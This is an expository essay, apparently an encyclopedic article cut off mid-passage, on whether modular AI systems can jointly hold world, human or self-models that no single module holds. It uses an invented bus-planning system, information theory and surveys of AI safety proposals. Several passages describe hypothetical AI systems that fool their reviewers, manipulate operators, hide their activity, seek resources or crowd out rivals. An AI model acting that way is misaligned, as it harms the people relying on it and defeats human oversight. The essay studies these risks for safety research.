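# World models distributed across modules that individually lack them

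## What does it mean for a system to model the world, people or itself?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is information that can be used to predict how an environment will change, including how it will change under different actions. Many AI systems consist of several components, and some proposals for safe AI rest on the claim that no component models the world at large, the people in it, or the system itself. The system as a whole may still have such a model. The information may be spread across the components so that no single one holds it, or it may be in the component that directs the others or in the documents that the system consults.

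Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of an internal model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s the program SHRDLU used a handmade model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. Handmade models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Deep learning revived the idea, because a neural network can build an approximation of its training environment without anyone writing it by hand.

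Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and notes that people have applied the name to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. This definition is too broad for questions of safety.

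### An invented example: the transit planner

A module is a component with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can test alone. A composite system is the modules together with the code, messages and storage that connect them. Take an invented example, a transit planner with which a city runs its buses. It has five parts:

- an arrival forecaster, which takes the positions of the buses, the hour and the weather, and returns the minute at which each bus will reach each stop;
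- a route solver, which takes those forecasts, the street map and the drivers' hours, and returns the timetable with the least total waiting time;
- a writer of public notices, a language model that turns a change of timetable into text for signs and phones;
- a store of passengers' complaints and past notices;
- an orchestrator, which is the component that splits a task, chooses which module does what and combines the results.

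Suppose a bridge closes for repairs. The orchestrator passes the closure to the route solver, gets a new timetable back, and sends it to the notice writer. It also fetches from the store the notice about last year's closure and the complaints that followed, and adds both to the notice writer's input. Documents, logs or notes that reach a module this way are called retrieved context.

The designers built none of these modules to model the public, and they could truthfully describe the forecaster as a tool for buses, the solver as one for timetables and the writer as one for sentences. The question is whether the planner still holds information that could be used to predict what passengers will believe, tolerate or do.

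### State and prediction

The planner has a table of where every bus is now. That table is a state representation, which describes the environment's current state but gives no rule for how it changes. A world model includes such a rule. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, when the system takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of this function whose error stays within a stated bound. It distinguishes this usage from that of papers that call a representation of the state alone a world model.

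*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a careful account of the state-only kind of model. Its example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images into motor commands. Between input and output, the network's activations (the numbers that its units compute) contain the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The test compares two ways of getting that plan. In the first, a person derives it directly from the real room. In the second, the camera produces an image of the room, the first part of the network turns the image into activations, and a readout function turns the activations into a plan. If the two results agree, the activations contain the model. Both the readout and the function from room to plan must be simple, for instance linear. An elaborate readout could compute the plan itself,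 so agreement would not show that the network had done so.

Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) likewise defines a world model as a set of states plus a mapping from inputs to states. On the stricter usage, both definitions describe only state representations. This difference matters in practice because a perfect table of bus positions doesn't show what happens when the bridge closes.

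The arrival forecaster falls between a state representation and a full world model. It predicts change, but it learned from ordinary operations, in which dispatchers acted as they usually do. Zhu points out that a passive predictor like this averages over the actions in its training data, which limits its use for planning. The forecaster can predict when the 8:10 will arrive on a normal Tuesday, but it may not reliably predict what will happen if somebody holds the 8:10 for five minutes.

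Successful behaviour doesn't reliably show that a system has a coherent model. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a consistent street map. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. Li and colleagues similarly note that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but they find it unhelpful to call that table a model of the game.

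A safety claim that a system lacks a world model needs a different criterion, which is whether the system's information permits prediction, however untidily it is stored. A table listing how passengers react to each possible notice would predict their reactions as well as a theory of passengers would, for the cases it contained. A patchwork of rules therefore counts as a world model for the cases it covers, though it may fail just outside them.

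### Models that nobody built

An explicit model is a part that somebody built to make predictions, such as the route solver's formula for travel times under a changed timetable, which a reader can identify from the design documents. An implicit model is one that nobody built but that a researcher can recover from a system's activations or behaviour. The best-known case is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. Later investigations, which Li and colleagues cite, found that the network also relied on various brittle shortcuts, so the implicit model explained only part of its play.

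Language models are the relevant case for the planner. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text, which is full of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu argues that a network can learn how environments behave from this task alone, without a separate objective for it, though the training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions. The notice writer is such a network. Its designers wanted it to write sentences about buses, but its training text presumably also contained a lot about how people react to bad news.

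A world model can also be recovered from an agent's behaviour, without access to its activations. Richens and colleagues give an agent either-or goals and infer from its choices which outcomes it treats as more likely. They use this method to prove that sufficiently general agents must contain world models. They add that the proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not whether the agent plans with it.

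Recovery from activations usually relies on a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable off a system's internal states. They run inputs for which they already know the variable's value through the network, record its activations, and train the classifier to predict the variable from them. They leave the network itself unchanged and test the probe on new examples. For the planner, one might record the notice writer's activations on several thousand old notices and train a probe to tell which of them drew complaints. A good score suggests that the information is present in readable form, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that it does not show whether the network uses that information. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving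 each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy still scored 71.2% on the random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats the caution that a linear probe's failure shows only that the variable is not linearly readable at the point where the researchers looked.

### People

A human model is information that can be used to predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers who wrote about such models in 2019, distinguish what people would want on reflection from how they judge, such as by approving of whatever looks good in the time available. They use the term for models of how people judge. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people will answer yes or no to a description of an outcome. For the planner, predicting whether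 people will accept the notice announcing a detour is different from predicting whether the detour will get them to work on time.

Even designers who try to keep information about people out of a system find it difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant used public transit as their test case and noted that, because a transit system exists for people to use, it is hard to specify the task without modelling them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

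A network's implicit model of a person can be very small. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 network that learned only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked the sentiment of the text, and Li and colleagues interpret this neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. When the experimenters fixed the neuron at one, the network continued reviews in a positive tone, and when they fixed it at zero, the tone turned negative.

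In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes reached accuracies between 94% and 98% on conversations not used in training. The researchers call the information they read the chatbot's "user model". A person's age is only a piece of state until one can infer from it what the person will want or do, at which point it becomes part of a human model. A second experiment bears more directly on that step, because the researchers altered the activations and this changed the chatbot's answers. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct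 flights were available.

There is some reason to doubt the probes' accuracy, because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned traits, and the wording may have made those traits obvious. Chen and colleagues answer that accuracy generally rose in the network's deeper layers, which suggests that the probes detected more than the raw text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison. He computes a floor, the score that simple inputs such as the text itself already allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows, then measures how much of the gap the probe recovers. He rechecked four influential claims of this kind, including the claim that language models represent their users' demographics. Some were still supported after comparison with the floor, but the text itself largely explained the results behind others.

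### The system itself

A self-model is the information a system has about itself: that it exists, what its parts can do, and what its outputs cause. A system could in principle know a great deal about the world without having a self-model. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 blog post, describes a hypothetical predictor that has learned from the news about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico. The predictor runs on that supercomputer, but nothing in its world model identifies the project as the predictor itself.

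In the discussion under the post, its author said a system could learn how its own decisions affect the world if it had both a record of its operations and knowledge of their effects. He proposed withholding the record. A critic replied that nobody knows how to do this, since a system that affects the world will often predict it better by taking its own influence into account. The planner has some of both the record and the knowledge by design. Its orchestrator needs a list of what every module can do, and its store holds past notices next to the complaints that followed them.

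A system can model itself to different degrees. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels of situational awareness. At the first three, a system identifies itself as an AI, then recognises its context, then its training. At the fourth it reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future, and at the fifth it predicts its own behaviour. How far existing models have progressed is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public test may have memorised it. The studies it weighs on this point date from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

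### Where a model of the public could be

If the planner does model its passengers, that model could be in any of three places. The orchestrator may hold it, since it receives every task and every result. It may be in the intermediate representations, which are the text, numbers or internal network activations that one module passes to the next. Or it may be in the retrieved context, where years of complaints already describe how people reacted.

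A model held by the orchestrator alone would be unexpected, given what the designers claimed, but testing that component could in principle reveal it. A distributed model can be recovered from the modules together but not from any single module. It can be fragmented or synergistic. In a fragmented model, each module holds a piece. The forecaster might contain the hours when people crowd the stops, and the notice writer the phrases that calm them. A synergistic model consists of information available only from several sources combined. Suppose the store files complaints by bus number, the solver's records show which bus ran on which route each day, and the buses rotate among routes. Finding out which routes make passengers angry would then require both sets of records.

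## Why would a system without such models be safe?

A system that can predict how people judge can also mislead them, and one that can predict the effects of its own outputs can choose outputs to produce those effects. Some researchers have therefore argued for building AI without the information needed to make these predictions. Most of them were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Others would divide the work among many limited systems.

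### Leaving out the human model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want an AGI to design a new city's transit system. The engineers first run it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it returns a plausible design with metrics and arguments supporting it. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now give it the real city's data depends a good deal on whether the system models people. The engineers can check a design only with their own judgement, and a system that predicts their judgement can satisfy them with either a good design or a bad one that looks good. If the system knows about transit but not about people, their approval is better evidence that the design is sound.

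A calculation with invented numbers shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers like, so they approve 80% of its bad designs. The probability falls to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.32), or about 63%, although the system produces no more bad designs than before.

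Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and a model of humans raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement meant to check them. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

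Leaving out the human model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If engineers keep repairing the system until its designs pass review, the repairs will tend to favour versions that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when engineers change the system, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every output to its reviewers as it runs.

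Their second argument is that engineers might have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, and the harm would then depend on what the faulty system knew. In their toy example, a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, so the system minimises what it should maximise. They would rather this happened to a system for solving puzzles than to one whose objective refers directly to human preferences. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology could infer what people overlook, which would make it easier for the system to hide its activity, break into secure computers and manipulate its operators. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Outsiders could also use an accurate record of what people value to choose what to threaten.

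Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive, and they offer several replies themselves. The task itself gives the system information about people, as their transit case showed. It is also unclear how to get much good out of a system that knows nothing about people. A perfect theorem prover would not by itself bring about a future anyone wanted, and written objectives usually omit things people care about. Some useful abilities may be hard to reproduce without copying human thinking. They advise modeling people very well or not at all, and deciding early which to do.

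They also suggest that training in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to produce a human model than training on text and video made by people. By that standard, the transit planner is more likely to contain a human model, because its notice writer is a language model trained on such text.

### Science without people

One way to act on this advice is to restrict an AI to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, an approach that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called STEM AI in 2020. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Garrabrant defended the approach against Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant thought that such a system might be able to do advanced science without modelling people, that this might be safer, and that its results might be enough to get the world through the danger from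 AI. He claimed only that all of this was likely enough to deserve attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic on each point, but he accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was an example of scientific work that needed no model of people.

By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant's main reason had changed to what an overseer could detect. To enforce a ban on all reasoning about people, the overseer has to distinguish it from reasoning about physics, which he considered feasible with perhaps twenty years of work. If the system may model people but not manipulate them, the overseer has to distinguish manipulation from other reasoning that also involves predicting people. Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that reliably. Shah was more optimistic, though he agreed it was the harder task.

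Shah's main objection was that a ban on human models also removes a safeguard. Overseers can comment on a system's answers alone, or also on how it reached them. Comments on its reasoning help catch bad reasoning, but they also carry a lot of information about the overseers, which the system will learn from. Shah conceded this drawback during the conversation, having not appreciated it before. He guessed that such comments might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, though he admitted making up that figure. In a sales or marketing system, they would add perhaps 1%, because the task already requires so much of this information. He concluded that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task.

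The transit planner is closer to marketing than to physics on this scale. The complaints it stores help the city oversee it, but somebody could also use them to predict passengers. Deleting them would make the planner less able to predict people and its mistakes harder to notice.

Shah also expected the protection to fail as systems became more capable. A very capable science system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. An audience member added that a system might reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning frightening, though less so than human models, and Shah thought a ban would probably have to cover it too.

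### Leaving out the self-model

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes proposes a system that learns as much as possible about the world, including people, but not about itself. The oracle learns to fill in missing pieces of data, perhaps all the data on the internet. Users ask it for scenarios rather than advice. For example, they ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and if the answer describes a combination of two therapies, they try that combination.

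Byrnes argued that a system would not manipulate people, deceive them or try to preserve itself if nothing in it represented the fact that it was a program running on a real machine. In the discussion below the post, he distinguished two ways in which a process can come to favour useful actions. Bacteria hit on such actions by chance, and natural selection then preserves the behaviour. A person can take a useful action the first time by foreseeing its results. Byrnes considered the second way the dangerous one. It requires a record of the system's own operations and knowledge of their effects, both described in the previous section. For example, an oracle might contain the fact that programmers change their behaviour when a certain memory register reads 1, but it cannot plan to use that fact if nothing in it represents that it writes to that register.

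Byrnes saw some remaining hazards. A cure that the oracle predicts might also cause a plague that its answer leaves out as a detail, so users should ask follow-up questions about side effects. If the oracle succeeded, it would get news coverage, and if it kept reading the news, it would build a model of itself from the outside, as it would of anything else. Byrnes suggested asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle. Composite systems add a more direct route to a self-model, since their logs can return a system's own outputs to it.

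Shah, whose reply to Byrnes appeared in the previous section, agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of a system that pursues goals. But he doubted whether anyone could build one on purpose, or tell in advance whether a given system would turn out that way. Byrnes had to correct one of his own examples for a similar reason. He had claimed that an idealised computer that searched through all possible predictive programs would contain no notion of itself. Although the search itself contains no such notion, the program it selects might. Engineers who train a neural network face a similar problem, because they understand the training procedure much better than the network it produces.

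One commenter raised a further objection that matters for composite systems. They recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine could not run, although it had no information about them. A program can cause this kind of harm without foresight, so the absence of a self-model would not prevent it. Byrnes accepted that chance and selection could still produce such behaviour, but thought it much easier to control.

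The other objection came from experience at a company that sold advertising insights. The company removed personal details from its data and met the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people on average. This is one person's recollection, and nobody in the discussion checked it. It illustrates how removing the obvious records may not remove the information, because a combination of fields can identify someone even when no single field does.

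### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single AGI agent. He expects developers to build services that each do a bounded task with bounded time and computing power. Together, these services could do any task people wanted, including developing new services. His standard example is machine translation, which might one day far exceed human ability but would still only translate text.

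Drexler's safety case rests partly on competition for resources. He argues that a service that must deliver good results with limited resources can devote little computation to anything else, so stronger optimisation for the task should leave less room for unrelated plans, such as plans for world domination.

Drexler also argues that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its internal state and outputs. He allows that inference can blur this limit, but only so far, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. The same limit applies to cooperating components: "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have". Engineers could therefore control what information an opaque network contains by controlling its inputs. They could also monitor which services a system uses.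 A system that organises food production would have ordinary reasons to use food preparation services, but a request about making neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

Despite these passages, Drexler does not want his services to lack models of the world and of people. He mentions tight limits on knowledge as one possible tool, but argues that broad knowledge is compatible with safety. A good translator has to know about history, sport and human motives, but this knowledge does not widen its task. He expects the same to hold for tasks as large as engineering a city's transport. He also wants developers to train models of human approval on news, fiction, law and other records, and to use them as safety components. Kumar and Garrabrant would regard such a component as a source of risk.

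Drexler's design protects people mainly by bounding tasks and separating components that have different information and check one another's work. He argues that deceptive collusion is hard when many different components must take part and any critic could expose it. He grants that some configurations of stable components could behave harmfully in ways nobody expected. He says developers should learn to recognise and avoid those configurations, which he thinks is easier than confining an AGI that rewrites itself.

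The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent, partly because many tasks are hard to split between services. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how to divide that work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays.

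Engineers could instead let a training process choose the divisions, which Ngo expects to work better than having people design them. But then nobody would know what each part does, and Drexler's proposal requires every service to perform a specific, known task. Ngo points out that if a part only had to do some useful computation to count as a service, each lobe of the human brain would qualify, and the combination would still have all the usual safety problems.

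Ngo also doubted that anyone could keep the component in charge of the services small, because combining services for new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world and carrying out complex plans takes long periods of monitoring. If that component had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the component out of bounded services, in which case they would disagree about whether such a design could compete. Ngo still thought a superintelligent system of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a superintelligent agent with unbounded goals.

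In 2022, Soares argued more bluntly against AI services. He wrote that either the separate systems fail to capture what matters about intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough AGI to raise the whole alignment problem by itself. He was answering an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. His argument misses part of Drexler's position, which allows superintelligent components and relies on the structure around them for safety. It also covers only dangers that arise within a single component.

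In an argument directed at other proposals, Soares observes that much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and he expects AI systems to gain many abilities from sources other than training too. If he is right, testing each module at the end of training will miss anything the system learns later.

To act effectively, an agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of carrying out the plan. These can be divided among parts, none of which has all four. A listed company, for example, has a legal duty to its shareholders, a board that makes plans, employees who report on the situation, and the money and staff to act. Engineers can divide an AI system in the same way. In the transit planner, the city supplies the goal of shorter waits, the forecaster describes the situation, the solver plans, and the notice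 writer reaches the public. This division may make each part easier to inspect, but the system as a whole still pursues a goal.

### The argument in premises

For a composite system, the case for safety through missing models comes to this:

1. A system can deliberately manipulate people, or plan through its own effects, only if it has a suitable human model, self-model or world model.
2. No module of this system has such a model.
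3. So the system does not have one.
4. So the system cannot deliberately manipulate people or plan through its own effects.

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest part of the argument, though both premises are also open to doubt. If reasoning about agents in general is enough for an attack, the first premise has to cover more kinds of model than these three. The second could be false if information leaks through the task, and it is hard to verify because it is difficult to tell what a trained network contains. Even if both premises were true, 3 would not follow without a further assumption about what the modules can do together.

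Kumar and Garrabrant do not take this step. They discuss whole systems with and without human models, so their argument starts from 3 and leaves open how to establish it. Byrnes likewise writes about a single predictor. Proposals that build an explicit world model as a separate component do not need the step for that model, because its location is part of the design.

Drexler comes closest to stating this inference when he remarks that a component cannot transfer information it does not have. The remark is sound for information missing from the system's combined inputs. If no input to the planner depended on how passengers react, no exchange between its modules could reveal their reactions. But checking each module's inputs separately can miss information that is available only when they are combined. In the example of the rotating buses, neither the complaints nor the solver's records alone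 show which routes make passengers angry, but any component that receives both can work it out. Drexler also warns that combinations of components can behave unexpectedly, which suggests that he would not defend the inference in general. Ngo's comparison with the lobes of a brain is in effect an objection to it.

Engineers do rely on the step when they test modules one at a time and then describe the assembled system as free of such models. The planner's designers would rely on it if they showed that the forecaster, the solver and the notice writer each failed to predict complaints, and then told the city that the planner could not predict them.

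## Can a whole hold a model that none of its parts holds?

A system can have a model even if none of its modules does. Two examples small enough to work by hand prove this. In each, two modules together determine something that neither determines alone.

### A grid and two coins

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of the four cells of a two-by-two grid. One module holds the robot's row and another holds its column. Someone who reads neither module guesses the right cell a quarter of the time. Reading one module raises this to half, and reading both makes the answer certain. The position is fragmented because each module holds a piece of it.

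Now suppose that each of two modules holds the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. Call the results X1 and X2. The target, Y, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Computer scientists call this function exclusive or, XOR for short:

| X1 | X2 | Y = X1 XOR X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of X1. Reading only one module therefore doesn't help anyone guess Y, but reading both always gives the right answer, so the information about Y is synergistic.

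Mutual information puts numbers on this difference. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about Y, or entropy, measured in bits. For n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n. The mutual information between a source X and a target Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

On the grid, the uncertainty about the cell starts at 2 bits. Learning the row leaves two possible cells, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the row gives 1 bit of information. The column also gives 1 bit, and together they give 2. With the coins, the uncertainty about Y starts at 1 bit, and learning X1 leaves it at 1 bit. Each coin alone gives 0 bits about Y, and the two together give 1.

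An auditor who tested the grid's modules one at a time would find half of the robot's position in each, which might raise suspicion, but testing the coins one at a time would reveal nothing about Y. Testing every pair of modules would also fail if there were three coins and Y were 1 whenever an odd number of them showed 1, because Y would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1 given any two coins.

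Both of these targets are states, but a world model also needs a rule for how things change. The transit planner's rotating buses show that sources can jointly supply a rule. Suppose there are two buses and two routes, a coin toss each morning decides which bus runs where, and nine in ten complaints come from passengers on the harbour route. Each complaint names only the bus. Because the buses swap at random, about half of the complaints name each bus, and the split would be the same if nine in ten came from the other route. Somebody who matches the complaints by date with the route solver's records can predict that whichever bus the planner sends to the harbour tomorrow will probably draw most of the complaints.

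### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to sort the information that several sources give about a target. With two sources, it has four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information (Un1 and Un2) that the other lacks. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the equation for two sources, which in shortened notation is:

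I(X1, X2; Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

The information from each source alone is the redundant part plus its own unique part:

I(X1; Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2; Y) = Red + Un2

There are three equations and four unknowns, so we have to choose a definition for one of the parts before we can calculate the others. The coins are an exception. Each coin alone gives 0 bits, so under any definition that keeps the parts nonnegative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero and the whole bit is synergistic.

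The answer for the grid is ambiguous. Co-information is the sum of the information each source gives separately, minus the information they give together. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that this equals redundancy minus synergy. For the grid it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so redundancy and synergy are equal, but they could both be 0 bits or both be 1 bit.

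Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. For every cell, the row and the column each give 1 bit, so the redundancy is 1 bit. That leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. This is a strange description of two modules that hold entirely different facts, and it arises because the definition treats equal amounts of information as the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the definition does not capture redundancy fully satisfactorily. If independent sources were defined to have no redundancy, the row and the column would each have 1 bit of unique information instead. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the desired requirements for a definition of redundancy are incompatible, so no single definition suits every purpose.

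Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This is a reasonable standard for claims that a whole exceeds its parts, but a safety auditor needs a broader one. If the row and column modules each hold 1 unique bit, the grid contains no synergy and so nothing counts as emergent, yet the two modules together still locate the robot exactly. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a system lacks a model because each module lacks it, even when there is no synergy.

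### What a group knows

Logicians have studied a similar question about groups of agents, which may be people or networked computers. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every situation no member can rule out. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) calls this the most common notion in the literature and credits it to the 1995 work of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

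On the grid, the agent who knows the row rules out two cells, and so does the agent who knows the column. Together they leave one cell. The two coins have four possible pairs of results. Each agent rules out two pairs and is left with one in which Y is 0 and one in which Y is 1. Combining what the agents know leaves only one pair, so the group has distributed knowledge of Y. The logic treats the two examples alike because it represents whether an agent knows the answer, but not how close the agent is to knowing it.

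*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* gives another example, in which one member knows a fact and another knows that this fact implies a second one, though neither may know the second fact. In the planner, the orchestrator might have a report that the bridge is out of service, while an old memo in the store records that people crowd onto the trams whenever this happens. Predicting crowded trams requires both the current state from the report and the rule from the memo.

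The logic makes the strong assumptions that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A trained network that predicts complaints correctly nine times in ten would not count as knowing anything about them. The logic is therefore better for showing that a distributed model is possible than for describing the information in real networks, which is usually partial and sometimes wrong.

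### Splitting a world model into smaller machines

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) deals with complete world models. It represents each one as a transducer, a machine with memory that turns a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations and rewards. At each step, the input x and the memory r determine the probability of each combination of output y and next memory r′, written Pr(y, r′ | x, r). This meets the stricter definition of a world model because the predictions depend on the actions.

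In their simplest example, also a grid, one transducer tracks the robot's horizontal position. It adds one for a move to the right, subtracts one for a move to the left, stops at the edges, and ignores moves up or down. Another transducer does the same for the vertical position. A third receives both positions and returns a reward. Given the moves "right, up, right", neither position transducer could predict where the robot would end up, but the two together could. Splitting the work can also require far fewer memory states. On a 100-by-100 grid, each position transducer needs 100 states, while a single machine that did the work of both would need 10,000.

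Boyd and colleagues show that connecting transducers in this way always gives another transducer, whose memory consists of all combinations of the parts' memories. They also prove that if each part is the smallest model that predicts its own outputs as well as possible, the combination is the smallest such model of the whole. No extra central component has to hold the model of the whole.

Boyd and colleagues then work out when the process can be reversed to split a large world model into smaller ones. A part can become a separate machine if its present memory, together with the inputs still to come, contains everything from the past that bears on its future. They measure departures from this condition with Intransducibility, a sum of mutual informations over time, which must be zero for the part to be separated. When the memory cannot be observed, they use Acausality, which is positive if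 a part's past outputs still depend on future inputs after accounting for past inputs. A real machine cannot react to inputs it has not yet received, so a positive value means that the part is not a machine driven by the proposed inputs. Using either quantity, their procedure repeatedly removes the smallest part that the remaining variables can drive, until no more can be removed.

They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary Mars rover. The rover's camera images depend on its motor commands only through its position, so navigation can be a separate machine. The rover's commands don't affect the weather, so the weather can be separate too. The battery and the heating cannot be split, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater depends on the battery's power. If designers split them anyway, the two modules would presumably have to send each other information.

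Boyd and colleagues want to split world models because smaller pieces should be easier to inspect. The same mathematics shows that machines can form a world model together even if each lacks one. But it covers only networks in which information flows one way, so it doesn't cover the planner, whose orchestrator gets results back and sends out new tasks. The calculations also require probabilities over long histories, which may be impractical to obtain, and the same world model may split in more than one way. Boyd and colleagues have not yet tested the method on trained systems.

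### The room and the cockpit

Philosophers have argued about a related case, the Chinese Room, since Searle described it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to a program that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying, such a program would answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include that fact. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese text and English rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's. Because he would still understand no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

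According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and texts understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and texts and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese. Searle also accused the systems reply of begging the question, since its only ground for saying that the system understands Chinese is that the system gives the right answers.

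We can make a safety argument without settling this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the narrow conclusion that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding. A system that only appeared to understand passengers could still predict what would calm them. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are good, so its rules and texts must contain, in some form, the information that people seldom eat burned hamburgers. That information is a small human model. If the man memorises the rules and texts, the model still exists, now in his head. However, the room is an imperfect example of a distributed model, because a reader of Chinese could presumably recover most of the information from the written material alone.

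*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes a better example, in which the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner prepares to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend its flaps and slats, which change the shape of the wing so that it still produces enough lift. The lowest safe speed for each setting depends on the plane's weight, which appears on a cockpit display. One pilot opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum manoeuvring speed with the flaps and slats retracted, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilots then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, around the edges of their airspeed dials to the listed speeds. Ten to fifteen minutes later, when the plane begins to slow, they change the wing's shape as the needle approaches each bug.

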